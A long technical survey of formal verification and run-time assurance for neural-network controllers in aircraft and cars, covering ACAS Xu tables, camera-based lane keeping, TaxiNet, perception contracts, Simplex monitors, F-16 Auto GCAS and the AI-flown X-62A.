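The official tables are much smaller than that estimate, and binary decision diagrams are another way to compress them. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) uses five tables, one for each previous advisory. Each has nearly 90 million states and takes up 944 MB.

A binary decision diagram is a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, in which each answer determines the next question. If every state beyond a certain distance has the advisory "clear of conflict", a few questions about distance are enough to determine the advisory for all of them. When two branches would continue with the same questions and answers, the diagram stores that part once and both branches lead to it. Collision-avoidance tables contain large regions with the same advisory, so this saves a lot of space.

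The diagrams take up 1.8 to 2.8 MB each, about 12 MB in total. Boniol and colleagues checked the finished program against every entry and confirmed that it reproduces every advisory exactly. Like the 2026 Safety Nets, the diagrams store no scores, so they can handle only one other aircraft at a time. Even so, a table of advisories with roughly 450 million entries can fit easily into an aircraft computer without any learned component. The case for a network would be much stronger if it could also store the scores accurately.

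The same researchers tested five of the older ACAS Xu networks against the official tables. The networks matched at least 92 percent of the "clear of conflict" entries, but only 57 to 70 percent of the turn advisories. Some of this mismatch may arise because the networks imitate an earlier version of the tables with fewer grid points. Still, the results show how a high average can hide errors where they matter most. If 95 percent of a table's entries are "clear of conflict", a network that always gives that advisory is 95 percent accurate but never advises a turn. A Safety Net corrects every disagreement with the table, so it does not depend on the network's average accuracy.

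### The table can be wrong

A Safety Net guarantees agreement with its table, but not collision-free flight. If the robot's table listed "go" at 15 metres, a Safety Net would reproduce the mistake and drive the robot into the collision zone.

From simulated encounters, Julian and colleagues estimated about 15.5 near mid-air collisions per 100,000 encounters for the ACAS Xu table and 12.7 for a network trained to imitate it. They attribute the improvement to the network's smoother behaviour between grid points. A Safety Net that rounds its inputs to grid points would lose this advantage, because it never runs the network between them.

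Boniol and colleagues also used their diagrams to check the official tables against the ten properties that Katz and colleagues wrote for the networks. When the previous advisory was a weak turn, the tables violate property 7, which bans strong turns when the aircraft are well separated in altitude. Katz and colleagues stated this property for only one network, so it may be too strict for the others. Either the tables or the property needs correcting, and comparing a network with the tables cannot show which.

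### Between the grid points

Christensen et al. say that rounding departs from the original design because that design interpolates scores between grid points. Julian et al. and Boniol et al. both describe a system that uses the nearest grid point, in which case rounding changes little. Either way, the result depends on the grid spacing.

The simplified horizontal system rounds the direction of the other aircraft to a multiple of 9 degrees, which can change it by up to 4.5 degrees. At a distance of 5,000 feet, that moves the other aircraft's apparent position by almost 400 feet, close to the 500-foot limit for a near-collision. At 40,000 feet, the shift can exceed 3,000 feet. The designers can allow for such errors when they compute the table, or use a finer grid, but halving the spacing of three inputs makes the table eight times as large.

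### Why the method does not scale

With k levels for each of n inputs, a grid has kⁿ points. For 20 levels, the number grows as follows:

| Inputs | Grid points | Time at a million points per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8,000 | less than 0.01 seconds |
| 5 | 3.2 million | 3 seconds |
| 8 | 25.6 billion | 7 hours |
| 12 | 4.1 × 10¹⁵ | 130 years |

Jia and Rinard checked their larger network at roughly a million points per second. Twelve inputs are enough to describe a drone's position, velocity, orientation and rotation. A thousand processors, each running at that speed, could check a grid of four quadrillion points over those inputs in about seven weeks, but a table with one byte per point would take up four million gigabytes.

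The check also requires the right answer for each of those points, and the backward calculation that produced the ACAS X table becomes impractical for the same reason as the check. With camera input, neither task is feasible, because even a small image consists of thousands of numbers, and no table lists the right steering command for every possible image.

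## Steering and taxiing by camera: proofs about images

A camera-based controller has no table of correct outputs to check against, so anyone verifying it first has to decide which images the proof should cover and what the network should output for them.

The requirement on the vehicle is usually clear. Everyone understands what it means for a car to stay in its lane, for example, but a lane is hard to define in terms of pixel brightness, as Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) point out in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*.

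### Why a ball of pixel changes is the wrong set

Instead of defining the relevant images, researchers often let each pixel of a real image change by at most a small amount ε:

|xᵢ − x⁰ᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

where x⁰ is the original image. They call this set a ball, and they try to prove that the network's output hardly changes inside it. Verification tools handle balls well, but balls describe weather badly.

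Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1, the asphalt has a brightness of 0.4 and the lane marking 0.7. With ε = 0.01, the ball includes images with slight camera noise but not images with fog, which changes many pixels by much more than that. With ε = 0.15, it includes an image in which asphalt and marking are both 0.55, so the marking has vanished. With ε = 0.3, it includes an image in which the marking has moved a metre to the left, because the old marking can darken to 0.4 and a strip of asphalt can brighten to 0.7. A good network should steer differently when the marking moves, so at this size the property is false for networks that respond correctly to lane markings.

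A ball lets every pixel change independently, but fog or darkness changes them together. A better set would contain only the combinations of pixel changes that a disturbance can produce.

### One number for the strength of the fog

Ghalan and colleagues built such a set from pairs of images taken at the same camera position, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. Between the two they blend:

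x(s) = x_clear + s · (x_disturbed − x_clear), for s between 0 and 1

A pixel with a brightness of 0.4 in clear conditions and 0.8 in fog has a brightness of 0.6 at s = 0.5. The verifier has one unknown, s, instead of thousands of pixel brightnesses. It divides the range of s into 16 pieces and uses bound propagation to calculate bounds on the steering output for each piece.

The study used two roads in CARLA, a driving simulator: a highway, and an urban arterial road with tighter corners. The car drove at a constant 20 mph, and a network controlled only the steering, which it set five times a second. The researchers trained two networks for each road, one in clear conditions only and the other in clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. The four networks had between 5,152 and 101,888 units. The researchers kept them small because larger networks take longer to verify, and trained each to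 imitate a bigger one.

They needed a simulator because a camera on a real car cannot take pictures from exactly the same position in two kinds of weather. They tried a public collection of paired real images, but the pairs came from separate drives, so the viewpoint had changed as well as the weather. They also tried a standard formula for fog, which produced images that closely resembled the simulator's fog but had a much larger effect on the network.

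### From the width of a lane to a steering limit

The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.164 metres, including mirrors, which leaves 0.668 metres on each side. If the steering is wrong by a small constant angle Δδ for T seconds, the car moves sideways by

y = v²T² Δδ / 2L

where v is the speed and L the distance between the axles, here 3.005 metres. With T = 1.85 seconds, an error of about 0.84 degrees uses up the whole 0.668 metres. The network expresses steering as a fraction of its 70-degree limit, so the tolerance is 0.0120.

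At regular intervals along the road, the verifier bounds how far the disturbance can shift the network's steering from its steering on the clear image. The researchers then average these shifts over the route, counting left and right with opposite signs. They certify the network if the average stays within the tolerance in both directions for every choice of disturbance strength at each point.

The arterial road has 133 of these places. Ten strengths at each would give 10^133 combinations, which Ghalan and colleagues note are impossible to drive or sample. The verifier doesn't have to go through them, because the worst possible average is the average of the worst shift at each place. Running the network 1,330 times, ten at each place, would be enough to find the worst of the 10^133 combinations. The proof adds coverage of the strengths between those ten.

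### Driving results and verdicts

The researchers also tested every network in the simulator for three laps under each condition at full strength. The table leaves out the clear condition, where the shift is zero by definition. The car leaves its lane when its centre is more than 2.19 feet (0.668 metres) from the centre of the lane.

| Road | Trained in | Condition | Driving | Furthest from centre (feet) | Verdict |
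|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear only | fog | stayed in lane | 1.32 | certified |
| Highway | clear only | night | left lane | over 2.19 | not certified |
| Highway | clear only | low sun | left lane | over 2.19 | not certified |
| Highway | all four | fog | stayed in lane | 0.37 | certified |
| Highway | all four | night | stayed in lane | 0.85 | certified |
| Highway | all four | low sun | stayed in lane | 0.54 | certified |
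| Arterial | clear only | fog | left lane | over 2.19 | not certified |
| Arterial | clear only | night | left lane | over 2.19 | not certified |
| Arterial | clear only | low sun | left lane | over 2.19 | not certified |
| Arterial | all four | fog | stayed in lane | 1.95 | not certified |
| Arterial | all four | night | stayed in lane | 1.00 | not certified |
| Arterial | all four | low sun | stayed in lane | 2.19 | certified |

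Ten of the 12 verdicts match the driving, and no certified network left its lane. The six matches on the highway are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers chose T = 1.85 seconds based on when cars on that highway began to leave the lane. They kept that value for the arterial road, where four of the six verdicts match. The one network certified there used its entire margin in low sun. The verifier did not certify the same network at night, although it never strayed more than a foot then.

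The two networks that drove well but failed verification can exceed the tolerance, so loose bounds do not explain the failures. The researchers found patterns of strengths along the road that raise the average to 1.18 times the limit in fog and 1.21 times at night. No single strength does so, and the simulator applies one strength to the whole road, so the test drives could not have revealed the problem. Real fog does come in patches, but these patterns require every change in strength to push the steering the same way.

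The results for the clear-trained network on the arterial road are the study's main argument for checking intermediate strengths. The values are fractions of the tolerance:

| Condition | At full strength | At the worst single strength |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.69 | 1.01 (s = 0.41) |
| Low sun | 0.37 | 1.87 (s = 0.60) |

Checking only at full strength would have certified the network in both conditions, yet the car left its lane on every lap. The car drove at full strength, where the average was well within the tolerance, so the intermediate values can't explain why it left its lane, although Ghalan and colleagues say they do. The criterion must have missed whatever sent the car out of its lane, and the verdict was right for another reason. The researchers leave driving at the intermediate strengths to future work.

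### What a "certified" network could still do

Averaging over a whole lap can hide almost any local error. Suppose the disturbance makes the network turn the wheel from straight ahead to its 70-degree limit at one of the 133 places and has no effect elsewhere. The average shift is 1/133, or 0.0075, which is within the tolerance of 0.0120. The average shift is zero if the disturbance moves the steering left for half the lap and equally far right for the other half.

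The researchers averaged over the lap because judging each network by its worst single image made them reject networks that drove well. A brief error that soon reverses hardly moves the car. But their formula describes an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, and the places they check are 1.6 seconds apart, so an average over two or three neighbouring places would fit the formula much better than an average over the lap.

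The verdicts on the arterial road also depend on the fitted constant T. The tolerance shrinks as the square of T grows, so reducing T from 1.85 to 1.84 seconds brings the fog value of 1.01 back below 1. At 1.5 seconds, roughly how long human drivers take to react to a surprise, the patterns behind the two refusals would reach only 0.78 and 0.80 of the tolerance. The highway verdicts stay the same while T varies by a factor of 1.7.

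Blending a clear image with a foggy one does not reproduce thinner fog, because fog removes more contrast from distant objects than from near ones. If dense fog leaves half the contrast of a lane marking 20 metres away, it leaves about 3 percent at 100 metres. Fog half as dense would leave 71 and 18 percent. An equal blend of the two images leaves 75 and 52 percent, so the distant marking is much too clear, and no other blend of them matches a uniform fog. At night, the simulator turns on the headlights, so the image halfway between day and night shows a road in half daylight with the headlights at half brightness. The fog formula's strong effect on the network suggests that such differences can matter even when two images look alike.

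Finally, all the images come from fixed positions on the route. If the car drifts, its camera records the road from other positions, and the proof does not cover the network's output there. To cover those positions, a verifier needs a way to determine which images the camera would record from each one.

### TaxiNet and a generated camera

Researchers have tried several ways to do this on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that guides an aircraft along a runway or taxiway. A camera on the right wing looks ahead, and a network estimates the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ. A simple rule then sets the steering angle:

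φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

An aircraft that is 5 metres off the centreline and pointing parallel to it therefore steers 3.7 degrees back towards it. According to *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Boeing's main requirement was to stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. The proofs below mostly use looser limits of 8 or 10 metres.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) replaced the camera with a second neural network that generates images. (Guy Katz, who led the ACAS Xu study, is a different researcher.) The generator was trained as part of a generative adversarial network, against another network that tried to tell its images from real ones. Its inputs are the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that stand for everything else, such as whether a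 centreline dash is in view. Joining the generator to a small version of TaxiNet makes a single network that takes these four numbers as input. Ranges for the four numbers then replace "all images that look like a runway", and the usual closed-loop tools can be applied.

The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells and calculated where the aircraft could go from each. If it starts within 10 metres of the centreline and 10 degrees of straight ahead, it ends up near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The method could not rule out that an aircraft near the edge and pointing outwards leaves the runway before it gets near the centre. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) later analysed two steps of the loop as one large network, which reduced the number of cells where the aircraft might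 end up from 661 to 240.

All of this holds only for images the generator can produce. It learned from 10,000 simulated images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway, scaled down to 8 by 16 grey pixels. The researchers also narrowed the range of the two extra numbers because values at the edges produced images with visible flaws. One generator they tried produced only views between the centreline dashes, so a proof based on it would have skipped every image with a dash in front of the aircraft. They caught the problem by measuring how far each training image was from the nearest one the generator could produce. That test can't detect what is missing from the training images, such as snow or another airport.

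Even pixel noise can take the aircraft outside what the generator covers. *SAVER* (2024) added random noise to each pixel and started the aircraft 5 metres off the centreline with a heading error of 10 degrees. After 100 metres of taxiing, the probability that the aircraft was within 1 metre of the centreline was below the required 90 percent.

### Emergency braking with a better imitation of the camera

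The generated-camera approach has improved quickly on a second problem, in which a car must brake for a stationary obstacle. Researchers divide the starting distances (up to 60 metres) and speeds (up to 30 metres per second) into 10,000 cells. Cai and colleagues proved 2,669 cells safe, found collisions in 3,463 and could not decide the remaining 3,868. Making the controller act five times a second instead of 20 made the car brake slightly worse but left only 3.5 percent of cells undecided, because the tool's errors had fewer steps in which to build up.

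In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) resolved every cell at the original rate of 20 decisions a second. They proved 6,536 cells safe and found collisions in 3,464, using 1,043 hours of graphics-processor time. Most of the collisions are unavoidable. In their model, full braking slows the car by 7.93 metres per second every second, so no controller can stop in time from 31.5 percent of the starting range.

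They also designed a more faithful replacement for the camera. The extra numbers in the older generators have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell which lighting or weather a proof covers. In the new model, each extra number is a physical quantity with a stated range. Its colour images scored 0.82 on a standard scale where 1 is a perfect match in structure, while the older generator's scored 0.49. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) instead drops the extra numbers, because training generators for variety conflicts with the tight sets of images that a verifier needs. But a model that gives only one image per position cannot represent changing light.

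The complete result, however, is for grey images from an older generator, whose structure score was only 0.45. With the new colour model, Akinwande and colleagues had decided just over 80 percent of the cells. They had also replaced the benchmark's attention-based network, a type common in modern vision systems, with a simpler one. In ten hours of processor time, they could verify 120 cells with the simpler network but only ten with the original, which estimates distances more than twice as accurately. No theorem relates either generator's images to those from a real camera.

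### Replacing the network with its error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoided images altogether. They ran the full TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images and counted how often it was wrong. They sorted headings into three classes and positions into five. For headings, the counts give these rates:

| Actual heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
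|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A random draw from such a table then replaces both the camera and the network. Combined with a simple model of the aircraft, this gives a Markov chain, a system in which the current state fixes the probability of each next state. A program can calculate the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees. The size of the network doesn't matter, because the calculation uses only its error rates.

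The probabilities for the first two decisions are easy to work out by hand. At the first decision, an aircraft on the centreline and pointing straight has a 27 percent chance of an unnecessary right turn and a 12 percent chance of an unnecessary left turn. In this coarse model, a second turn in the same direction counts as exceeding 35 degrees, and the chance of this happening within two decisions is about 1 percent.

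An additional check uses the network's internal values to reject images on which the network is likely to be wrong. It accepts 82.1 percent of the images. If it rejects one, the system takes another, and the system stops after a set number of rejections. The same calculation with the error rates for accepted images gives about 0.4 percent.

These probabilities are exact for the Markov chain, but its error rates are estimates. None of the 2,101 images with the aircraft heading left led to a heading estimate of "right", so the chain gives that mistake a probability of zero. The true rate could still be about 0.14 percent. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to account for this uncertainty, but only for very short runs, because the calculation took more than two hours for longer ones.

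A more serious weakness is that the model treats each mistake as independent of the last. If the aircraft keeps pointing straight, this gives a chance of 0.304⁵, or about 0.3 percent, of five "left" estimates in a row. But if glare lasting several seconds causes the mistakes, five in a row may be nearly as likely as one. The same applies to the check, because a second photograph taken into the same glare will probably fail too.

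The rates also hold only for conditions like those in the 11,108 images. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) reduces this problem by using a separate table of errors for each environment condition. This helps with known conditions if there are enough images of each.

### Perception contracts

Instead of measuring how often the network is wrong, engineers can state how wrong it may be. A perception contract gives, for each true state x of the vehicle, a set M(x) of acceptable estimates. It has to meet two conditions:

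- **Conformance:** in every state and environment covered, the network's estimate is in M(x).
- **Correctness:** the vehicle stays safe if the controller receives any estimate in M(x).

The car from earlier sections needs 52 metres to stop from 25 metres per second. If the contract lets the network overestimate distances by at most 10 percent, an engineer can have the car start braking, and keep braking, as soon as the estimate falls below 61 metres. While the estimate is higher, the true distance is at least 55 metres, and it is still almost 53 metres a tenth of a second later, when the controller decides again. This proves that the car can stop in time if the network meets its contract, and the proof doesn't need to describe the images.

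Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* that network verifiers cannot check whether a network conforms to its contract. The contract relates the network's estimate to the true distance, but a verifier can only relate the estimate to the pixels, because the true distance is not among the network's inputs. Researchers therefore measure conformance on samples. When Hsieh and colleagues introduced the approach for lane keeping, the contract matched the network more than 90 percent of the time in some conditions but much less often in others.

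Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, applied perception contracts to a simulated aircraft that lands by camera from 2.3 kilometres out. They started with a wide range of light levels and sun angles. Whenever the proof failed, they removed the conditions in which the estimates were worst and tried again. After 12 rounds, they had a contract that guarantees a safe landing in the remaining conditions. These exclude some conditions with nearly normal light, in which glare from the sun hides the runway.

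The network conformed to this contract on 92.4 percent of samples. The researchers simulated 30 landings inside the approved conditions, and all were safe. Eight of ten landings outside those conditions failed. This is good evidence that the map is useful, but the theorem applies only if every estimate conforms. Roughly 410 of the approximately 30,000 estimates from the 30 landings broke the contract, or nearly 14 per landing, so the theorem covered few of these flights, if any. The errors happened to be harmless, perhaps because they were small or brief.

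A contract for a racing drone had an even lower conformance rate of 72.4 percent. Its results were similar, with all 20 flights safe inside the approved conditions and 19 of 20 failing outside them. Li and colleagues warn that the measured conformance rate means little if conditions in use differ from those sampled.

A vehicle also can't check the contract as it drives, because it would need to know its true state. In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) use the contract in reverse. Their system infers all the true states that could have produced each estimate and acts on the most dangerous one. In simulated cruise control, this prevented 33 of 45 safety violations and made trips 2.8 percent longer on average. They attribute the other 12 violations to estimates that did not conform to the contract. The network that infers the possible states is also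 learned from data, so it can leave out the true one.

### Larger driving models

Carmakers are moving towards much larger networks that turn camera images directly into a planned path. Some are vision-language-action models, which also take in and produce text. The largest steering network that Ghalan and colleagues verified has about 100,000 units. Mitra and colleagues note that modern networks can have billions of parameters, too many for most formal verification.

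Error tables and perception contracts avoid the size problem, but they need a point where one part of the system passes another an estimate, such as the distance to the car ahead. A model that maps images directly to a path may have no such point. Engineers could compare the path with the true scene, but they would then have to specify which paths are acceptable in every traffic situation.

Some of the new models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives engineers something to check. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a run-time monitor that compares this reasoning with the planned path. It could catch a model that writes "yield to the pedestrian" and then plans to drive on. The monitor's reliability varies with the type of driving decision. Agreement between the reasoning and the path also doesn't guarantee that the plan is safe, because a model that fails to detect the pedestrian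 may write "the road is clear" and plan to continue.

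## Aircraft with a backup controller: monitoring at run time

When a network is too large to verify, engineers can add a simpler program that overrides it before it causes harm, an approach called run-time assurance. Their proof then concerns the simpler program and the vehicle, and doesn't depend on what the network computes.

### The Simplex design

The best-known version, Simplex, originated at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. A main controller, which can be a neural network, is normally in control. A backup controller can do much less, perhaps only brake or climb, but engineers can verify it. A monitor checks each command from the main controller and substitutes the backup's command when necessary.

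The monitor has to act before the vehicle is in danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not crashed yet, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor must therefore keep the vehicle within R, the smaller set of states from which the backup can still ensure its safety.

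Let s be the vehicle's state, u the main controller's command and b(s) the backup's command. As before, f(s, u) is the state that follows, here one decision period later. The theorem needs two conditions:

- **Backup:** from every s in R, the vehicle stays safe during the period and f(s, b(s)) is in R.
- **Monitor:** it accepts u only if the vehicle stays safe during the period and f(s, u) is in R. Otherwise it uses b(s).

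A vehicle that starts in R therefore stays safe forever. The next state is in R by the second condition if the monitor accepts the command, and by the first if it doesn't. The same reasoning applies to every later period.

The proof does not depend on how the main controller chose u, so the result holds even if the commands are random. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore replace or retrain the main controller without repeating the proof.

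### A car approaching an obstacle

Suppose that the car from earlier sections is travelling at 25 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second, and the monitor makes a decision every 0.5 seconds. The backup controller simply brakes, and needs 52.1 metres to stop the car. If the monitor lets the main controller continue, the car covers another 12.5 metres before the next decision. The monitor must therefore brake as soon as the distance is below

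52.1 + 12.5 = 64.6 metres.

Suppose that the perception system overstates the distance by 15 metres. When the monitor receives a distance of 64.6 metres, the true distance is 49.6 metres, which is less than the car needs to stop, and the car hits the obstacle at about 5.5 metres per second. If the monitor makes a decision just before the reported distance reaches 64.6 metres, it waits another half second, and the car hits the obstacle at about 13 metres per second. Both collisions can happen even though the monitor follows its rule and the proof is correct.

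Engineers who use Simplex have to show that the monitor's state estimate is accurate enough, that the vehicle moves as the model predicts, and that a safe fallback exists, but they don't have to prove anything about the network. If the main controller and the monitor both get the distance from the same network, one mistake can make both fail.

The limit of 64.6 metres also assumes that the main controller never accelerates and that the monitor never misses a decision. The second assumption is hard to guarantee on modern processors, according to Xu, Ganguli and colleagues, in *Building Safe Autonomous Systems Using Imperfect Components*, because running times vary widely and the longest are rare. They recommend limiting how many deadlines a program may miss in a row and calculating what those misses do to the vehicle. For the car, each extra allowance moves the braking point further out:

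| Allowance, added to those above it | Monitor must brake by |
|---|---|
| Main controller holds its speed | 64.6 m |
| It may accelerate by 3 m/s every second | 71.4 m |
| The monitor may miss one decision | 91.8 m |
| Perception may overstate the distance by 15 m | 106.8 m |
| A wet road may halve the braking force | 172.2 m |

A monitor that reads the main controller's command can sometimes use a smaller margin, because it needs to allow for acceleration only when the controller commands it. The other allowances always apply. With all of them, the car brakes for an obstacle almost seven seconds away, even on a dry road with perfect sensors.

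### How the F-16 avoids the ground

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) of the F-16 fighter works on the same principle, with a human pilot as the main controller. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, according to Hobbs and colleagues. Auto GCAS rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

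The system relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop it. It continuously predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery began now. When that path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It hands back control once the aircraft will clear the ground. A pilot can dive steeply without triggering it, as long as there is still room to recover.

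The designers' first requirement is to do no harm, the second is not to interfere with the pilot, and the last is to prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots do so. If a sensitive version prevents 98 percent of crashes when on, but half the pilots switch it off, it prevents 49 percent overall, far fewer than a version that prevents 90 percent and stays on.

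To define a nuisance activation, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at various speeds and angles and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded from the results that an activation is acceptable if it comes no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the manoeuvre could still avoid the ground. An aircraft falling as fast as the one over Arizona drops at least 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

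Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both pages are undated, so the counts probably come from different times. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98 percent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, the cause of 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths. Neither page gives the number of needless activations, so the saves can't be weighed against them. As of May 2026, the Air Force was still expanding and upgrading the system, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

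Auto GCAS has an easier task than a monitor for a driverless car because the ground doesn't move, engineers have mapped it in advance, and the system doesn't have to recognise anything in a camera image. But Auto GCAS does not activate during landing or refuelling, if the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre, or if a subsystem it depends on has failed. In these cases the aircraft is outside R or the monitor is off, so the theorem's guarantee does not apply.

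### Which safeguards surrounded the AI pilot

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a modified two-seat F-16 that AI agents have flown since December 2022 in a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents learned to dogfight through billions of simulations. Early versions beat human pilots in all five simulated fights, but Defense News (2024) notes that their designers had not yet trained them to follow safety rules, including limits that keep a pilot from breaking the aircraft.

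According to Breaking Defense (2024), the team wrote safety algorithms for the agents and flew 21 other test missions before the real dogfights. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, then moved on to attacks and finally to nose-to-nose passes. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently, but Edwards Air Force Base says they never had to during the dogfights.

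This is encouraging evidence about the agents, but it is not a Simplex proof. The safety pilots were both monitor and backup, and nobody can verify a person the way they can verify a braking rule. The pilots also had very little time. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* quotes an officer saying the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds apart.

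Engineers also retrained the agents daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of software during the tests, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. A safe flight by one version is weaker evidence about the next version, whereas a Simplex proof would have covered both.

A year later, researchers tested a system with such a proof on the same aircraft, but with a human pilot at the controls instead of an AI. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter called Guardrails that blends two commands instead of switching between them:

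command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

Far from any limit, λ is close to 0 and the pilot flies normally. At the edge of R, λ is 1 and the backup has full control. The backup manoeuvre is a 180-degree turn at constant altitude.

In 14 tests over five flights, pilots tried to break the limits, including an altitude floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a virtual fence. The aircraft crossed none of these boundaries, but it exceeded its g-force limits by fractions of a g. The researchers had only capped the g-force that Guardrails could command, because in their model the aircraft approaches a commanded value without overshooting. The real control system is more complicated and did overshoot. A larger margin or a better model would fix this.

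The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind and changes in airspeed. In some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly, a danger that none of the enforced limits covered. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack.

AI agents have since flown other aircraft and taken on harder tasks. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an agent had flown a standard F-16 fitted with an autonomy kit, whose pilot can switch between human and AI control. In other tests, the X-62A completed 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that the agents used live data from an infrared sensor. A collision monitor for such flights would need its own reliable estimate of the other aircraft's position, which a terrain database cannot supply.

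### Calculating the safe set in flight

R is a simple formula for the car, but computing it in advance for an aircraft is usually impractical because there are too many state variables. The monitor can instead test one state at a time. It predicts the next state, simulates the backup controller from there, and checks that the simulated path stays safe and ends in a small set of states that engineers already know to be safe, such as level circling flight.

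One such simulation takes little computation. The Guardrails model has eight state variables, and a 180-degree turn at 200 metres per second and a bank of 60 degrees takes about 37 seconds. In steps of 0.1 seconds, the monitor calculates 370 steps, or about 3,000 numbers, for each decision. Some other filters must also calculate how the path would change if the starting state were slightly different. This adds 8 × 8 = 64 equations to the original eight, and Singletary and colleagues designed their blending rule to avoid them.

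Checking a single path assumes that the model is exact. To allow for wind and measurement errors, the monitor can use reachability analysis to compute a set that encloses every path the backup might take. For a large class of systems, Hobbs and colleagues describe how to obtain an enclosing box from one simulation with twice as many variables as the original model. Their filter then checks the corners of the box. Eight variables give 256 corners, 12 give 4,096, and 20 give more than a million.

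Analysing only the backup is still far easier than most closed-loop proofs about networks. But the enclosing set grows with time, so the monitor may intervene too early if the recovery takes long. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes an underwater vehicle for inspecting pipes that uses online reachability to allow for uncertainty about its surroundings, including currents whose effects its designers only partly know.

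Checking the path only at separate moments can also miss a violation between them, as could Bak and Tran's search. Smaller steps solve this but require more computation, and a wider margin solves it but causes earlier interventions.

The backup controller can itself be a neural network if a monitor checks its output at run time. The network proposes a recovery path, and the monitor simulates the path and stores it only if it is safe. If the network later fails to find a new safe path, the vehicle follows the last stored one. The proof depends on the simulation and on the vehicle's ability to follow the path, but not on the quality of the network's proposals.

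### When there is nowhere safe to go

The fallback depends on the vehicle. A car can usually stop, a drone with rotors can land, and a spacecraft can move into a safe orbit. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so designers often have it circle instead. These fallbacks may not last. A circling aeroplane eventually runs out of fuel, so a proof that it can circle forever applies only to a model that leaves out fuel. Stopping can also be dangerous. If a car brakes to a halt on a railway crossing to avoid an obstacle, a monitor that checks only for the obstacle ahead would classify the stop as safe.

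Sometimes two limits require different responses. Suppose an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross into forbidden airspace, and the only pull-up that clears the ground leads across the boundary. If separate monitors each have their own backup, both will try to take control. Researchers looked for this kind of conflict in the tables of TCAS II. One experimental system resolves it as a human pilot would, by dealing with the most urgent danger first. The rules are then consistent, but the aircraft may still enter the forbidden airspace. Hobbs and colleagues explain that an integrated monitor might find a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, but would take more time and money to develop.

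If no available manoeuvre is safe, R is empty at that point and the theorem gives no guarantee. An engineer can then only aim to reduce the damage, for example by braking to lower the speed of an unavoidable impact.

### Repeated switching

A monitor that returns control as soon as it can may take it back almost immediately. Suppose the car from the example is 64.5 metres from the obstacle. The monitor brakes, and half a second later the car is 52.8 metres away and has slowed to 22 metres per second. The monitor requires only 51.3 metres at that speed, so it returns control. If the main controller holds its speed, the car is 41.8 metres away after another half second, and the monitor brakes again.

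The theorem still holds, because the car never leaves R. But repeated switching can wear out the actuators and alarm the passengers, and the car may make no progress on its task. Auto GCAS avoids repeated switching by continuing the recovery until the aircraft is on a safe path. A monitor can also require an extra margin before it returns control.

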